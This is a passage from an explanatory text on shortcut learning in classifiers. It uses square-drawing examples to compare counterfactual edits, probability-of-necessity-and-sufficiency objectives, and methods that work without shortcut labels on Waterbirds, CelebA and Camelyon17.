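|---|---|---|
| Blue square with its sides made unequal | not a square | equal sides are necessary |
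| Blue square pushed sideways into a rhombus | not a square | a right angle is necessary |
| Square redrawn in black | square | blue ink is not necessary |

If the rule could take any form, eight of the 64 would remain, because no drawing yet shows a figure with only one of the three features. If the conditions were alternatives instead, removing one feature would leave the label unchanged as long as another sufficient feature remained.

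A model learns from edited examples only the conditions that somebody thought to change. If the only edits turned squares into oblongs, for example, the detector would learn to rely only on equal sides. Nitish Joshi and He He reported in 2021 that edited examples in language data helped models learn the features people had changed, but could keep them from learning useful features that people had left unchanged. Photographs are also much harder to edit cleanly than drawings of squares.

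### Rewarding necessity and sufficiency

Another group of methods puts the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) into the training objective. Wang and Jordan proposed in 2021 to judge a learned representation by a combination of the two, and work published in 2023 applied the idea to learning features that hold across different environments. The combined quantity is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS),

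$$\mathrm{PNS} = \mathrm{PS}\cdot P(F=0,\,Y\neq y) + \mathrm{PN}\cdot P(F=1,\,Y=y)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the feature is present and $y$ is the class. It is the probability that an input would belong to the class with the feature and would not belong to it without the feature.

Two assumptions make PNS possible to estimate from ordinary data. Monotonicity means that adding the feature never takes an input out of the class. PNS is then the difference between two probabilities of class membership, one if every input had the feature and one if no input did. Exogeneity is the assumption behind the earlier formula for PS, that inputs with and without the feature would respond alike to having it. Under both assumptions,

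$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(y \mid F=1) - P(y \mid F=0)$$

For the first collection of drawings, which includes the 25 oblongs, the two ways of calculating PNS give very different results.

| Feature | PNS from changing the drawings | PNS estimated from counts |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Four equal sides | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Blue ink | 0 | 0.92 |
| Right angle and four equal sides together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

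The true probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) singles out the pair of joint conditions, so it is a good objective for training a classifier to find both. The PNS estimated from counts barely distinguishes the pair from a single condition, or even from the ink. As before, exogeneity fails because the features occur together.

In a 2026 application, Zhang and colleagues avoid this estimate by changing features inside the network. They study class-incremental learning, where new classes arrive in batches and the network keeps its earlier features fixed. A few cues may be enough to separate the first classes from each other but not from similar classes that arrive later. The contrast class grows, but the fixed features cannot represent cues they left out.

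For each example, the method finds a competing class with similar internal signals and moves the example's signals a short way towards that class. Training then minimizes

$$\phi(-m) + \phi(\bar{m}), \qquad \phi(u) = \frac{\log(1+e^u)}{\log 2}$$

where $m$ is the margin with the original signals and $\bar{m}$ the margin with the altered ones. The first term rewards a correct answer for the original, and the second rewards a changed answer after the alteration. If the altered signals still lead to the original class, the second term stays at 1 or more, so an example can keep affecting training even when its own margin is large. This counters the fading of the gradient directly.

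Monotonicity here means that whenever the altered signals give the correct answer, the original ones do too. The paper proves that the share of examples violating this is at most half the average error the loss is designed to reduce. Zhang and colleagues added the method to six existing systems, and accuracy rose by about 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. For example, one system's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.4% to 66.5%.

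These gains concern new classes, so they are not direct evidence about misleading cues. The method also measures what is necessary and sufficient for the model's answer, whereas the table of squares concerns what is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the class. On the trimmed squares, the competing examples have neither a right angle nor equal sides. Moving a square's signals towards theirs weakens both features together, so a detector that uses only the right angle can satisfy the loss. Only an alteration that removed one feature and kept the other would expose this detector.

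### Working without labels for the shortcut

Many methods that train without shortcut labels still use them to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues say this is true of virtually all the work in the field, and argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Lee and colleagues chose settings for several methods in two ways, either with those labels or with only average accuracy on the new data, and compared the resulting accuracy on the lowest-scoring group.

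| Method | Waterbirds, with / without | CelebA, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 / 62.5 | 81.1 / 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 / 44.1 | 77.2 / 24.4 |
| DivDis | 85.6 / 81.0 | 55.0 / 55.0 |

Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. DivDis's performance dropped the least when the labels were missing, but it scored 55.0% on CelebA, little better than guessing between two classes.

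Camelyon17, a set of images from different hospitals, is a test with no known shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad raised accuracy at the new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%, and D-BAT raised it from 80.3% to 93.1%. The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 gained 12.5 points without needing unlabelled slides from another hospital. All three gains are between 12 and 15 points, but the starting figures for ordinary training differ by almost as much. The choice of network and training settings therefore matters about as much here as the choice of remedy, and the final accuracies don't show which remedy is best.
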